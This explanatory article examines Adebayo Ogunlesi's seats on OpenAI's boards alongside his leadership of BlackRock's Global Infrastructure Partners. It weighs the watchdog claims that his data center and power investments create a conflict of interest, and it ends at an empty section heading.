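# Adebayo Ogunlesi's Seat on OpenAI's Board and His AI Infrastructure Investments

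## Ogunlesi's career and his appointment to OpenAI's board

Adebayo Ogunlesi is a Nigerian-born lawyer, banker and investor who joined the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in January 2025. OpenAI buys a very large amount of computing capacity, and its directors oversee the people who buy it. Ogunlesi also runs Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), which invests in data centers and energy, so OpenAI's spending can affect the value of GIP's investments.

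Watchdog groups object to his seat because of that overlap, which they call a conflict of interest, meaning that a director's outside interest could influence a decision he makes for the organization. Having a conflict is not misconduct, and companies often recruit directors who are active in business and have such ties. How much a tie matters depends on how close it is, what the director helps to decide, and what happens when a decision involves both interests.

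### From law and banking to infrastructure

Ogunlesi began as a lawyer. He clerked for Justice Thurgood Marshall at the US Supreme Court and practiced at the New York firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore, according to the biography BlackRock (2024) issued when he joined its board. He then spent 23 years at Credit Suisse. From 2002 to 2004 he headed its global investment banking division and sat on its executive board. He also served as the division's executive vice chairman and chief client officer.

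He left banking to help found GIP in 2006. Infrastructure investors like GIP raise money from large institutions, buy assets such as airports, ports and power plants, and earn fees plus a share of the profits if the assets do well. By January 2025 GIP managed more than $100 billion, and its holdings included Gatwick airport near London, the Port of Melbourne and several large offshore wind projects.

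BlackRock, an asset manager that oversaw about $14 trillion at the end of 2025, completed its purchase of GIP in October 2024. Ogunlesi stayed on as GIP's chairman and chief executive, became a senior managing director of BlackRock, and joined the Global Executive Committee that helps run the parent company. BlackRock added him to its board of directors on 19 November 2024. His outside interest therefore extends beyond GIP to BlackRock itself. BlackRock's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before their annual vote, describes 2026 as the company's first year as a fully integrated firm with GIP and two other acquired businesses.

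Ogunlesi sat on the board of Goldman Sachs from 2012 to 2024. For part of that time he was its lead director, who leads the outside directors when the chairman also runs the company. He must therefore have been familiar with the rules on directors' conflicts of interest when he joined OpenAI's board.

### The announcement of January 2025

OpenAI's board had changed almost completely by the time Ogunlesi joined. In November 2023 the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days. Most of the directors left afterwards, and OpenAI appointed new ones over the following year. NBC Miami presented Ogunlesi's appointment as another step in the company's move toward a for-profit structure.

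OpenAI (2025) announced Ogunlesi's appointment on 14 January. It cited his experience in corporate finance, infrastructure investment and global market strategy, and said he would complement directors with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, cybersecurity and regulation. It also expected his advice to help the company through what it called the global transformation of AI infrastructure. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, praised Ogunlesi's record in organizations with global reach and his skill in complex commercial settings. Ogunlesi said that thoughtful strategies and investment in infrastructure "will be key to unlocking AI's full potential."

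According to the Reuters report *Private equity investor Adebayo Ogunlesi joins OpenAI's board* (Tong, 2025), OpenAI said in a statement that Ogunlesi would advise it on securing access to the infrastructure it needed to develop AI. The announcement on OpenAI's website describes his counsel only in more general terms. This difference matters because a director who advises on how to obtain data centers and power is more closely involved in the purchases than one who reviews management's plans a few times a year. Neither text identifies the deals on which he would advise or explains what he would do if GIP or BlackRock had a stake in one of them.

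The timing helps to explain why OpenAI wanted someone with Ogunlesi's background. The day before the appointment, OpenAI published policy proposals in which, Tong reported, it estimated that $175 billion in global funds was waiting to be invested in AI projects. It warned that the money would go to Chinese-backed projects if the United States failed to attract it. OpenAI was looking for infrastructure and people willing to finance it, and Ogunlesi had spent nearly two decades bringing the two together. He runs a large infrastructure investor, which is both his qualification for the seat and the reason for the objection to his holding it. A retired infrastructure executive with no remaining holdings could have offered much of the same knowledge, but probably not as current a view of the market.

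### One board, then two

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and build products, and the nonprofit kept control of it. The board that Ogunlesi joined in January 2025 therefore governed both the nonprofit and a fast-growing business that needed enormous amounts of computing power.

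OpenAI reorganized on 28 October 2025. Its nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., became the OpenAI Foundation, and its business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time. When the reorganization closed, the Foundation held about 26% of the company's shares, worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

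OpenAI now has two boards with nearly the same members. The Foundation's board oversees the charity, its grants and its control of the company, and a committee of that board oversees safety and security across all of OpenAI. The board of OpenAI Group governs the business, where the spending on computing takes place. OpenAI put every Foundation director at the time on both boards except Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who chairs the safety committee and attends Group board meetings without a vote. OpenAI said it did this to avoid fragmented governance.

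Ogunlesi votes as a director of OpenAI's business and also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which can remove the business's directors, including him. The reorganization did not move him further from commercial decisions. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) described him as the board's expert in finance and investing, and pointed to a use for those skills beyond data centers. Nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is a single block of shares that it cannot easily sell, and someone has to work out how to turn it into money for grants.

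### Loyalty, independence and recusal

A director's legal duty of loyalty means that, when acting for an organization, he must put its interests ahead of his own and those of any other business he serves. Ogunlesi owes this duty to several organizations at once. As a director of the Foundation, he owes it to the charity and its mission. As a director of OpenAI Group, he owes it to a company with both shareholders and a public purpose, and as a director of BlackRock, he owes it to BlackRock. He also leads GIP, whose investors have entrusted it with their money and expect it to seek good returns.

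These obligations are usually compatible. But suppose OpenAI Group wanted to lease a data center from a company that GIP owned. OpenAI would want a low rent and GIP a high one, and Ogunlesi would owe loyalty to both. The Foundation would also have a stake, because an overpriced lease would reduce the value of its shares. This hypothetical conflict is the most direct kind, and less direct ones are harder to spot.

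OpenAI describes Ogunlesi as an independent director. The term generally means that the board judges a director free of ties that could impair his judgment. The test varies with the rule applied, but it usually concerns ties to the company on whose board the director sits. BlackRock classed Ogunlesi as a "non-independent director" when he joined its board in 2024. The two labels are consistent because he works for BlackRock but not for OpenAI.

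BlackRock's proxy statement also shows that a director can do business with a company and still count as independent. BlackRock's board follows New York Stock Exchange standards, under which an independent director must have no material relationship with the company. BlackRock does not treat ordinary commercial dealings as material if the terms are about the same as other customers would get. The board counts one director, Gregory Fleming, as independent although he runs a wealth management firm that does business with BlackRock. These standards do not bind OpenAI, but they show that a board can correctly call a director independent under its own rules even when he has a conflict over a particular contract.

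In such a case, a director usually recuses himself, which means declaring his interest and withdrawing from the discussion, the vote or both. OpenAI's newest director, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 while serving as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations in his government role. That recusal doesn't cover his work on the board, but the principle is the same and the terms are public. The announcement of Ogunlesi's appointment did not mention recusal. He may well have privately agreed to recuse himself from some decisions, since boards commonly handle the matter through internal policies.

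### The board in 2026

On 21 July 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, the founder and chief executive of the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the chief executive of the American bank BNY, would join both boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interpreted the appointments as preparation for a stock market listing, possibly in 2027. Ogunlesi is no longer the only director with the professional expertise to assess a large financing deal, so others could judge the terms if he recused himself over a conflict of interest. However, Vélez and Vince have their own ties to OpenAI, because both of their companies are its customers.

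Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who have criticized OpenAI's restructuring, listed Ogunlesi as one of ten Foundation directors in September 2026. All except Kolter also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. Christiano's appointment, announced that month, brought the total to eleven.

| Foundation director | Background or main outside role | Place on the OpenAI Group board |
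|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Chief executive of the AI company Sierra | Director |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Director |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Director |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Director |
| Zico Kolter | Head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University | Non-voting observer |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | Director |
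| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Chairman and chief executive of GIP | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer, former general counsel of Sony | Director |
| David Vélez | Chief executive of Nubank | Director |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY | Director |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Non-voting observer |

Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano would join the boards of both organizations, but the Foundation, which appoints OpenAI Group's directors, announced him as a non-voting observer at the Group. In the settlement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that allowed the restructuring, OpenAI had promised that by late October 2026 a second Foundation director would, like Kolter, have no vote on the Group board. Christiano appears to be that director. If so, OpenAI could keep its promise without Ogunlesi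 or any other voting director of the Group giving up a vote.

His position at BlackRock also continued into 2026. BlackRock's April proxy statement named him as GIP's chairman and chief executive and listed his OpenAI seat under the nonprofit's old name. Shareholders elected all of BlackRock's nominees, including him, on 20 May, and that month he spoke as GIP's chairman and chief executive at a BlackRock investment summit in Cape Town. BlackRock's undated *Board of Directors* page also gives GIP as his main job. The latest dated evidence of his GIP post is from May 2026, and that of his OpenAI seat is from September. This evidence does not indicate that he left either post, but it does not by itself establish that he still held them in December.

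## How OpenAI's decisions could affect Ogunlesi's investments

Ogunlesi owns BlackRock shares, may receive more of them for the sale of GIP, and is entitled to part of the profits of some GIP funds. OpenAI's spending could raise the value of all three. A single data center lease would barely move BlackRock's share price, but it could greatly increase the profits of a fund that owned the building.

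### What Ogunlesi owns and may still receive

BlackRock agreed in January 2024 to buy GIP for $3 billion in cash and about 12 million BlackRock shares. It deferred about 30% of the price, all in shares, for around five years. At the closing that October it issued 6.9 million shares, according to its results published by Fortune (2025). In its annual report for 2025, BlackRock said it would issue between 4.0 million and 5.2 million more if GIP's sellers meet certain performance targets. It estimated the value of this deferred payment at $4.8 billion. BlackRock does not name the targets in its note on the payment. If they depend on GIP's earnings, as is common in such sales, raising and investing more money for data centers would help the sellers reach them.

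Ogunlesi held 1,794,477 BlackRock shares on 31 March 2026, or 1.16% of the company, according to BlackRock's proxy statement. That was about seven times as many as Larry Fink, BlackRock's chairman and chief executive, held. At the end-2025 price of $1,070.34, Ogunlesi's shares would be worth about $1.9 billion. How GIP's sellers divided the price is not public, so his part of the deferred payment can only be guessed. His holding equals about a quarter of the shares that BlackRock issued at the closing, and a quarter of the deferred payment would bring him another 1.0 to 1.3 million shares.

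His annual pay is small by comparison. BlackRock paid him $4.0 million for 2025, nearly all of it a discretionary bonus. It also spent $6.0 million on his business flights under a lease with a company he controls. The lease has no evident link to OpenAI.

A single lease could affect Ogunlesi's carried interest more than any other part of his wealth. Carried interest is the share of a fund's profits that goes to its managers. Investors usually get their money back first, plus a minimum return, and the managers then take part of the profit, often 20%. Ogunlesi is entitled to carried interest and similar payments from "certain GIP funds," and he may also invest his own money alongside some of them. BlackRock counts carried interest as part of his pay only when he receives it, and his total for 2025 included none. His claim on a fund's profits could therefore grow for years before it appeared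 in a proxy statement.

GIP's owners and employees kept the carried interest in existing funds, according to *Asset Management M&A Case Study* by Kirkland & Ellis, one of the law firms that advised GIP on the sale. In future funds, about 60% of the carried interest goes to the combined GIP and BlackRock infrastructure team. ION Analytics' *Blackrock to acquire GIP for over USD 12.5bn* reported that GIP was then in the late stages of raising its fifth main fund, with a target of $25 billion. An article on the website Today in the Markets said the older, more generous terms also applied to funds GIP was still raising, but the site is a weak source for such a detail.

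Under these terms, the same profit could be worth more or less to Ogunlesi depending on which fund earns it. BlackRock does not disclose the names of his funds, his percentage of their profits, or the amount he has invested in them in its proxy statement. Without this information, nobody outside the firm can calculate what he would gain from a particular OpenAI contract.

### The AI Infrastructure Partnership and Aligned

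GIP's largest commitment to AI is through the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), which invests in data centers and the power they need. Not For Private Gain cites AIP as Ogunlesi's tie to OpenAI's market. BlackRock, GIP, Microsoft and MGX, a technology investor backed by the Abu Dhabi government, founded AIP in September 2024, four months before Ogunlesi joined OpenAI's board. The partners want to raise $30 billion from investors who take an ownership stake. With borrowing, they hope to invest as much as $100 billion.

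Tom's Hardware reported that the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company xAI joined the partnership after its launch, and that Cisco, GE Vernova and NextEra Energy take part as technology and power providers. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Represents AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), MGX, and BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners* (2025), however, counted Nvidia among the founders. It also named Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund and Singapore's state investor Temasek as anchor investors.

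xAI competes directly with OpenAI. A director of OpenAI learns where and when the company plans to expand, which would be useful both to a venture choosing where to build data centers and to a rival seeking the same power and chips. There is no evidence that Ogunlesi has passed on such information. It is also unclear whether xAI remains a partner. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) included it in February among the buyers of Aligned Data Centers, AIP's first purchase, but the companies did not list AIP's members when they completed the deal in July.

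Aligned develops data centers and leases them to technology companies. AIP, MGX and GIP agreed in October 2025 to buy all of it from funds managed by Macquarie, and closed the purchase on 21 July 2026. The deal valued Aligned at about $40 billion, including its debt. According to Aligned Data Centers (2026), the buyers committed another $5 billion to the company's growth, and at the closing it had 51 campuses in North and South America with more than 6.4 gigawatts of operational and planned capacity. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Bloomberg's *BlackRock's GIP Buys Aligned Data Centers in $40 Billion Bet* (2025) identified GIP as the leader of the group. Ogunlesi therefore ran the firm that led one of the largest data center purchases ever while he sat on the board of OpenAI, one of the largest users of data centers.

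### GIP's other data centers and power companies

GIP was a major data center owner before AIP existed. It bought CyrusOne with the private equity firm KKR for $15 billion in 2022, according to Data Center Frontier's *CyrusOne Secures Nearly $12 Billion in Financing for Data Center Growth*. CyrusOne operates more than 55 data centers in the United States and Europe. Pau reported in *Data Center Operator CyrusOne Lays IPO Groundwork* that the company was preparing to hire banks for a possible stock market listing. Investors would price the shares partly on how much computing they expected companies like OpenAI to need, so a listing would let GIP profit from that demand before most of the rent came in.

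GIP also owns companies that generate and store electricity. BlackRock listed the renewable power companies Clearway, Vena, Atlas and Eolian among GIP's investments when it announced its purchase of the firm. Power can be as valuable as the building, because a data center earns nothing without a grid connection. In January 2026, CyrusOne (2026) announced that it was working with Eolian on a 200-megawatt campus in Fort Worth, Texas, where existing power lines and substation capacity had sped up the project.

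In March 2026, GIP and the Swedish investment firm EQT agreed to make a much larger power investment by buying AES, an American utility and power producer. Bloomberg's *BlackRock's GIP and EQT to Buy AES for $10.7 Billion* (2026) reported a total value of about $33.4 billion including debt, and linked the deal to the electricity needs of AI data centers. EQT (2026) expected to complete the purchase in late 2026 or early 2027, so GIP may not own AES yet.

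### OpenAI contracts with a company GIP owns

OpenAI could sign a lease with Aligned or CyrusOne, or buy electricity from one of GIP's power companies. Searches found no OpenAI lease with Aligned or CyrusOne and no power contract between OpenAI and AES. That makes a large, publicly announced deal less likely, but it doesn't rule out a private deal or one with another of GIP's power companies. Data center owners often keep their tenants' names secret. Bisnow's *CyrusOne Lines Up $1B CMBS Loan For 2 Data Centers In Allen* described two Texas sites where two unnamed tenants pay nearly 91% of the base rent. The larger tenant is a cloud and information technology company.

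Suppose OpenAI leases a data center from a company that a GIP fund owns outright, and the owner receives $1 billion a year after running costs. Investors often value a building by dividing its annual income by the yield they require. At a 6% yield, the data center would be worth $1 billion divided by 0.06, or about $16.7 billion. If it cost $12 billion to build, the gain would be about $4.7 billion. A 20% carried interest on that gain would be about $0.9 billion, before debt, fees and the minimum return owed to investors.

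Ogunlesi would receive only part of that sum, because the managers share it. The infrastructure team gets about 60% in future funds, which would be roughly $560 million. If BlackRock kept the other $370 million or so, Ogunlesi's 1.16% of the company would correspond to about $4 million of it before tax. His carried interest could therefore matter far more to him than his BlackRock shares, although only the size of his shareholding has been published.

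If investors in this example required a 7% yield, the site would be worth about $14.3 billion and the gain would fall by half. The yield depends partly on how confident investors are that the tenant will keep paying, which is uncertain for a company that spends as heavily as OpenAI. A fund with a partial stake, such as GIP's in CyrusOne, which it owns with KKR and others, would also receive only part of the gain.

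At a 6% yield, every additional $100 million in annual rent that OpenAI pays adds about $1.7 billion to the value of the site. A lease at a fair market price would also enrich the fund, but OpenAI would get what it paid for. Judging whether such a deal harmed OpenAI would require knowing its terms and the competing offers, not just that GIP was the landlord.

### A cloud supplier rents from a GIP company

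OpenAI gets much of its computing from cloud companies. In 2025 it committed $300 billion to Oracle and $38 billion to Amazon. Both companies own some of their data centers and rent others, so either could use OpenAI's money to pay rent to Aligned or CyrusOne without GIP's name appearing in any contract that OpenAI's board reviews. A director might not recognize his own conflict unless someone had checked where the supplier planned to put the servers.

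OpenAI's spending could reach GIP's companies through its suppliers, and some of the necessary business ties exist. Bloomberg's *GIP Is Said to Team Up With EQT* (2026) reported that AES provides renewable power to Microsoft, an OpenAI shareholder and cloud supplier. GIP's companies also rent to cloud companies, as CyrusOne does at the two Texas sites. But there is no public evidence that AES's electricity runs OpenAI's models or that the Texas tenant works for OpenAI. No documented payment goes from OpenAI through a supplier to a GIP company.

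Stargate is the best-known of OpenAI's computing plans. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) described it as a $500 billion venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, whose name later came to cover all of OpenAI's data center plans. OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025, a week after appointing Ogunlesi to its board. A project of that size takes months to negotiate, so he is unlikely to have shaped it as a director. The Oracle and Amazon contracts came later, while he was on the board, but that does not show he influenced them.

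### OpenAI's spending raises demand across the sector

OpenAI buys enough computing capacity to affect companies it has no contract with. By April 2026 it had contracted for 10 gigawatts in the United States, a goal it had set for 2029. Aligned's entire portfolio, including sites it has yet to build, totals about 6.4 gigawatts. When one customer takes so much, sites and grid connections become scarcer, and companies that already have them can charge more.

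In August 2026 OpenAI announced a lease for a data center in central Ohio with 8 gigawatts of computing capacity. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build and own it. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) gave the lease term as 10 years, while SiliconANGLE reported 20. Nvidia is guaranteeing part of the financing and has reportedly agreed to cover losses of up to $105 billion if OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy can't find another tenant. Nvidia's role in AIP does not give GIP a share of the Ohio site.

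If the hypothetical lease above had gone to an unrelated owner such as SB Energy, that owner would have received the $4.7 billion gain. GIP would benefit only if the deal pushed up rents or property values elsewhere. That benefit could still be large, since a 1% rise in the value of a $40 billion company is $400 million. But all data center owners would share in the higher prices, and it would be almost impossible to tell how much of the rise came from one contract. GIP could even lose, because a competitor would have won the tenant and would be bidding for the same builders and power equipment.

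OpenAI is also one of many large customers. Data Center Frontier's *The Gigawatt Buildout Faces the Execution Test* described strong demand across the industry, including higher capital spending by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Other companies sometimes take capacity that OpenAI turns down. *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want* (O'Brien, 2026) reported one such case in March. OpenAI's well-documented spending probably helps GIP to some extent, but no one has measured the effect on GIP's holdings.

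### Microsoft and MGX invest in both OpenAI and AIP

Microsoft and MGX are both founding partners of AIP and investors in OpenAI. Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. MGX joined OpenAI's October 2024 funding round, and OpenAI named it as one of Stargate's initial equity funders. MGX also invested directly in the Aligned purchase. None of these investments is a payment from OpenAI to GIP or Ogunlesi.

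AIP needs money from its partners, including Microsoft and MGX, and could benefit from having them as tenants, so Ogunlesi, as head of GIP, has a reason to stay on good terms with them. OpenAI's board may have to decide matters on which Microsoft's interests differ from OpenAI's, such as the price of cloud services or how much computing to buy from Microsoft's competitors. Ogunlesi could then be judging the demands of a company whose cooperation his own firm wants. He would face a similar difficulty if MGX sought favorable terms for an investment in OpenAI.

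The double roles could also restrain AIP, because Microsoft's and MGX's OpenAI shares would lose some value if a landlord they partly owned overcharged OpenAI. Whether they gained overall would depend on how much of each business they owned. Partners in one venture also don't always cooperate elsewhere. O'Brien presented Microsoft's decision to take the Texas project as a sign of how far it and OpenAI had drifted apart. No documented OpenAI decision shows Ogunlesi favoring either investor.

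### BlackRock funds hold OpenAI shares

Some of the funds that BlackRock runs for clients could own OpenAI shares. OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026, according to the campaign Not For Private Gain. The campaign did not list the investors, who may have included BlackRock funds. If OpenAI goes public and joins the major stock indexes, BlackRock's index funds would probably have to buy its shares, regardless of what Ogunlesi or anyone else at BlackRock thought of the company.

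The effect on Ogunlesi would be small. BlackRock's clients would receive most of the gains on such shares, while BlackRock would collect fees. If BlackRock funds held $1 billion of OpenAI shares and charged 0.5% a year, BlackRock would receive $5 million a year. Ogunlesi's 1.16% stake in BlackRock would correspond to about $58,000 of that before costs and tax. Even if the funds held 100 times as much OpenAI stock, his stake would correspond to less than $6 million a year.

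This interest would also differ from a landlord's, because a shareholder gains when OpenAI pays less rent. It would usually match the interest of OpenAI's other investors, but it could conflict with the OpenAI Foundation's mission. For example, if the board delayed a profitable model for safety reasons, a fund that owned OpenAI shares could lose money, even if no GIP company had ever rented OpenAI a building.

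## What watchdogs allege and how strong their case is

Watchdog groups have raised Ogunlesi's conflict of interest on a website, in a tax complaint and in a study of OpenAI's restructuring. They have good grounds for saying he has an interest in OpenAI's spending, but they have not shown that it changed any decision. Their case therefore depends on how much harm such an interest can do without evidence of a suspicious contract.

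### The OpenAI Files

On 18 June 2025, five months after Ogunlesi joined the board, two nonprofit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*. The website has more than 50 pages and covers OpenAI's restructuring, its safety practices, Altman's conduct and the board's outside interests. Field reported in *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* that Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, had spent about a year collecting the material.

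Johnston drew on public sources such as corporate disclosures, legal complaints and news reports. Readers can check these, but the documents mostly show that a director has an outside interest, and rarely show what he told the board or how he voted. Johnston told Field that the groups were asking readers to draw their own conclusions.

The two groups said they had received no money, help or editorial direction from Elon Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor of OpenAI. Their statement does not name their funders. OpenAI declined to comment to The Verge, which published Field's article.

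The groups criticized Altman more harshly than the other directors. In the press release *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the head of the Tech Oversight Project accused him of "self-dealing," or using his position to enrich himself. The release attributes only "significant potential conflicts of interest" to board members. Filonov, in a summary also titled *The OpenAI Files*, wrote that the groups doubted the independence of directors with investments in companies that benefit from partnerships with OpenAI. This criticism fits Altman better than Ogunlesi, because there is no public evidence of a partnership between OpenAI and a GIP company. However, the campaign Not For Private Gain later cited the website's section on conflicts to document Ogunlesi's tie.

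In June 2025 the groups were mainly worried about the restructuring, which the board was overseeing. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had in May dropped a plan to free its business from the nonprofit's control, and now wanted to turn the business into a public benefit corporation. The change would remove a cap on investors' profits. Filonov noted that OpenAI had not announced that any director would recuse himself from these decisions.

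The restructuring could have benefited Ogunlesi only indirectly. Without a cap on profits, OpenAI could raise more money and spend more on computing, which would increase demand for data centers like GIP's. The link to fundraising is well supported, since OpenAI said the new structure would help it raise capital. But every other data center owner stood to gain in the same way, and OpenAI's investors had a much more direct interest in removing the cap.

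### The complaint to the tax authority

In July 2025 the Midas Project filed a complaint about OpenAI with the US Internal Revenue Service, citing GIP's data centers. OpenAI's nonprofit is a tax-exempt charity, so it must not serve the private interests of its insiders. Donald Summers, a nonprofit adviser, told Fortune (2024) that charities can own businesses and borrow money, but "they just can't be bought and sold for the benefit of private individuals."

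Anyone can file a complaint of this kind. The IRS may set it aside, ask the charity for information or open an audit. If the agency finds serious abuse, it can revoke the charity's tax exemption. It can also tax an insider who received more from the charity than he gave in return, at 25% of the excess and a further 200% if he fails to repay the excess in time.

That tax applies to a benefit that the charity has provided, directly or indirectly, to an insider. Above-market rent might qualify if the landlord were closely enough tied to a director, but a general rise in the value of data centers would not. On the public evidence, Ogunlesi's interest would therefore be a weak basis for a tax penalty, although the IRS could use an audit to look for contracts that aren't public.

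No outcome of the complaint is publicly known. Federal law generally forbids the IRS to reveal what it has done about a complaint, so its silence doesn't show whether it acted. OpenAI (2025) continued to file as a tax-exempt organization. Altman signed its nonprofit's return for 2024, the year before Ogunlesi joined the board, on 17 November 2025, four months after the complaint.

### Six directors out of ten

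In September 2026 a Not For Private Gain study counted six of the OpenAI Foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties to "OpenAI or its market." It was written by staff at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. The study took the ties of Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi from *The OpenAI Files*, so it does not independently confirm the earlier claims about those four. It added Vélez and Vince, who had joined in July.

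| Director | Outside interest | Kind of tie | How OpenAI's decisions could benefit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investments in companies including Helion Energy and Retro Biosciences | Investor in OpenAI's partners and suppliers | Contracts or investments that raise the value of his shares |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models | Customer | Lower prices or better access to models |
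| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer | Customer | Lower prices or better access to models |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Runs GIP, a partner in AIP | Sector-wide interest and possible supplier | Higher demand for data centers and power |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank | Customer | Lower prices or better access to models |
| Robin Vince | Runs BNY | Customer | Lower prices or better access to models |

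Ogunlesi is the only one of the six whose tie does not involve a known business relationship with OpenAI. The campaign could count him only because it included ties to OpenAI's market. Without such ties, the total would fall to five of ten on the Foundation's board, which is half, and from six of nine to five of nine on the OpenAI Group board, where Kolter has no vote, which is still a majority. Christiano has since joined the Foundation's board, so the campaign's figure is now six of eleven if he has no tie of either kind.

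Counting ties also gives each one the same weight. Directors tied to OpenAI's customers probably seldom need to recuse themselves, because a software contract with a bank would rarely require a board vote. But boards normally review commitments to spend tens of billions of dollars on computing. Ogunlesi's tie to OpenAI is less direct than the others, but the decisions that affect it are larger and more likely to come before him.

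Altman holds shares in companies that do business with OpenAI, and as chief executive he can propose those deals himself. He is the only one of these six directors whom OpenAI does not describe as independent, so other directors at least know to treat his proposals with care.

### The House inquiry and Musk's lawsuit

Congress has also asked about conflicts of interest at OpenAI, but its questions were about Altman. On 8 May 2026, James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to him as part of an inquiry into whether executives and directors use nonprofits' money to inflate the value of companies they own (House Oversight Committee, 2026). Comer focused on Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman had invested $375 million in 2021. Citing press reports, Comer wrote that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion. The deal would have valued Helion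 at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its earlier value.

Comer also raised the investments of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. He did not mention Ogunlesi, GIP or BlackRock. But he asked OpenAI to provide, by 22 May, all its conflict policies since 2015 and a briefing on the audit committee that reviews potential conflicts involving its directors and officers. A policy for directors would cover Ogunlesi, so the inquiry could produce documents relevant to his position.

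The allegation about Helion is much more specific than anything the critics have said about Ogunlesi. It includes the company, the sum, the valuation, and the claim that the person who stood to gain made the proposal. An equivalent case against Ogunlesi would need evidence that he had promoted a particular deal with a company GIP had invested in.

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers questioned Altman's honesty and brought up his stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI, including Stripe, Cerebras and Helion. Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* linked allegations from the trial to the House inquiry and reported that Republican attorneys general wanted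 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, to review Altman's investments.

Searches found no testimony about Ogunlesi, but the transcript fills at least 11 volumes, and reporters could easily have left out a brief mention of him.

OpenAI's board made its 2025 restructuring decision while Ogunlesi was a member. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk as a paid expert on nonprofit governance. According to Piedmont Exedra, he said the nonprofit gave up significant value in the restructuring without properly assessing what it received in return. He based his opinion on facts that Musk's lawyers asked him to assume. If he was right, the board did a poor job, but that would not show that any director's outside investments were the reason.

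The advisory jury sided with OpenAI. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The ruling does not settle the complaint against Ogunlesi, because his investments do not appear to have been an issue in the case.

### An interest in expansion

The critics' case is strongest on how fast OpenAI expands. When management proposes a large new computing commitment, the directors have to judge whether customers will pay for it, whether waiting would be cheaper, and what happens if the forecasts are wrong. Ogunlesi's firm, GIP, has invested heavily in the expectation that demand for data centers will keep growing. He could be honest and still be slower than a disinterested director to doubt a forecast his own firm relies on.

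Even without a contract between OpenAI and GIP, Ogunlesi would have a financial reason to prefer a faster expansion. If GIP's funds owned all of Aligned and its managers took 20% of the gain, a 1% rise in Aligned's value, about $400 million, would bring the managers $80 million. The true figure would be lower because GIP has partners in Aligned, and one OpenAI decision is unlikely to raise prices that much.

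An investor in data centers also has reasons to be cautious. If OpenAI ordered more capacity than it could pay for and then abandoned its leases, rents could fall across the industry and GIP's buildings would lose value. Ogunlesi might therefore be more alert to overbuilding than directors who haven't invested in data centers. But fund managers share in profits more than in losses, and a fund can sell a building before demand weakens, so on balance his incentives probably lean toward expansion.

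Directors' conflicts of interest matter more at OpenAI than at most companies, because its mission may require the directors to choose a slower or less profitable course. The attorneys general of California and Delaware acknowledged concerns about conflicts of interest and the board's independence when they approved the restructuring, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. The public, which OpenAI's mission is supposed to benefit, can't sell shares or vote against directors it distrusts, as an ordinary company's shareholders can.

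Ogunlesi has less influence over safety than his two board seats might suggest. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, listed four members of the committee that can halt a model's release: Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Ogunlesi was not among them. D'Angelo is a more obvious example of a director who might put business before safety, since he sits on that committee and runs a company that is an OpenAI customer. Ogunlesi's financial interest has more to do with how much computing OpenAI buys, and therefore how quickly it can train new models.

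### Expertise, common practice and recusal

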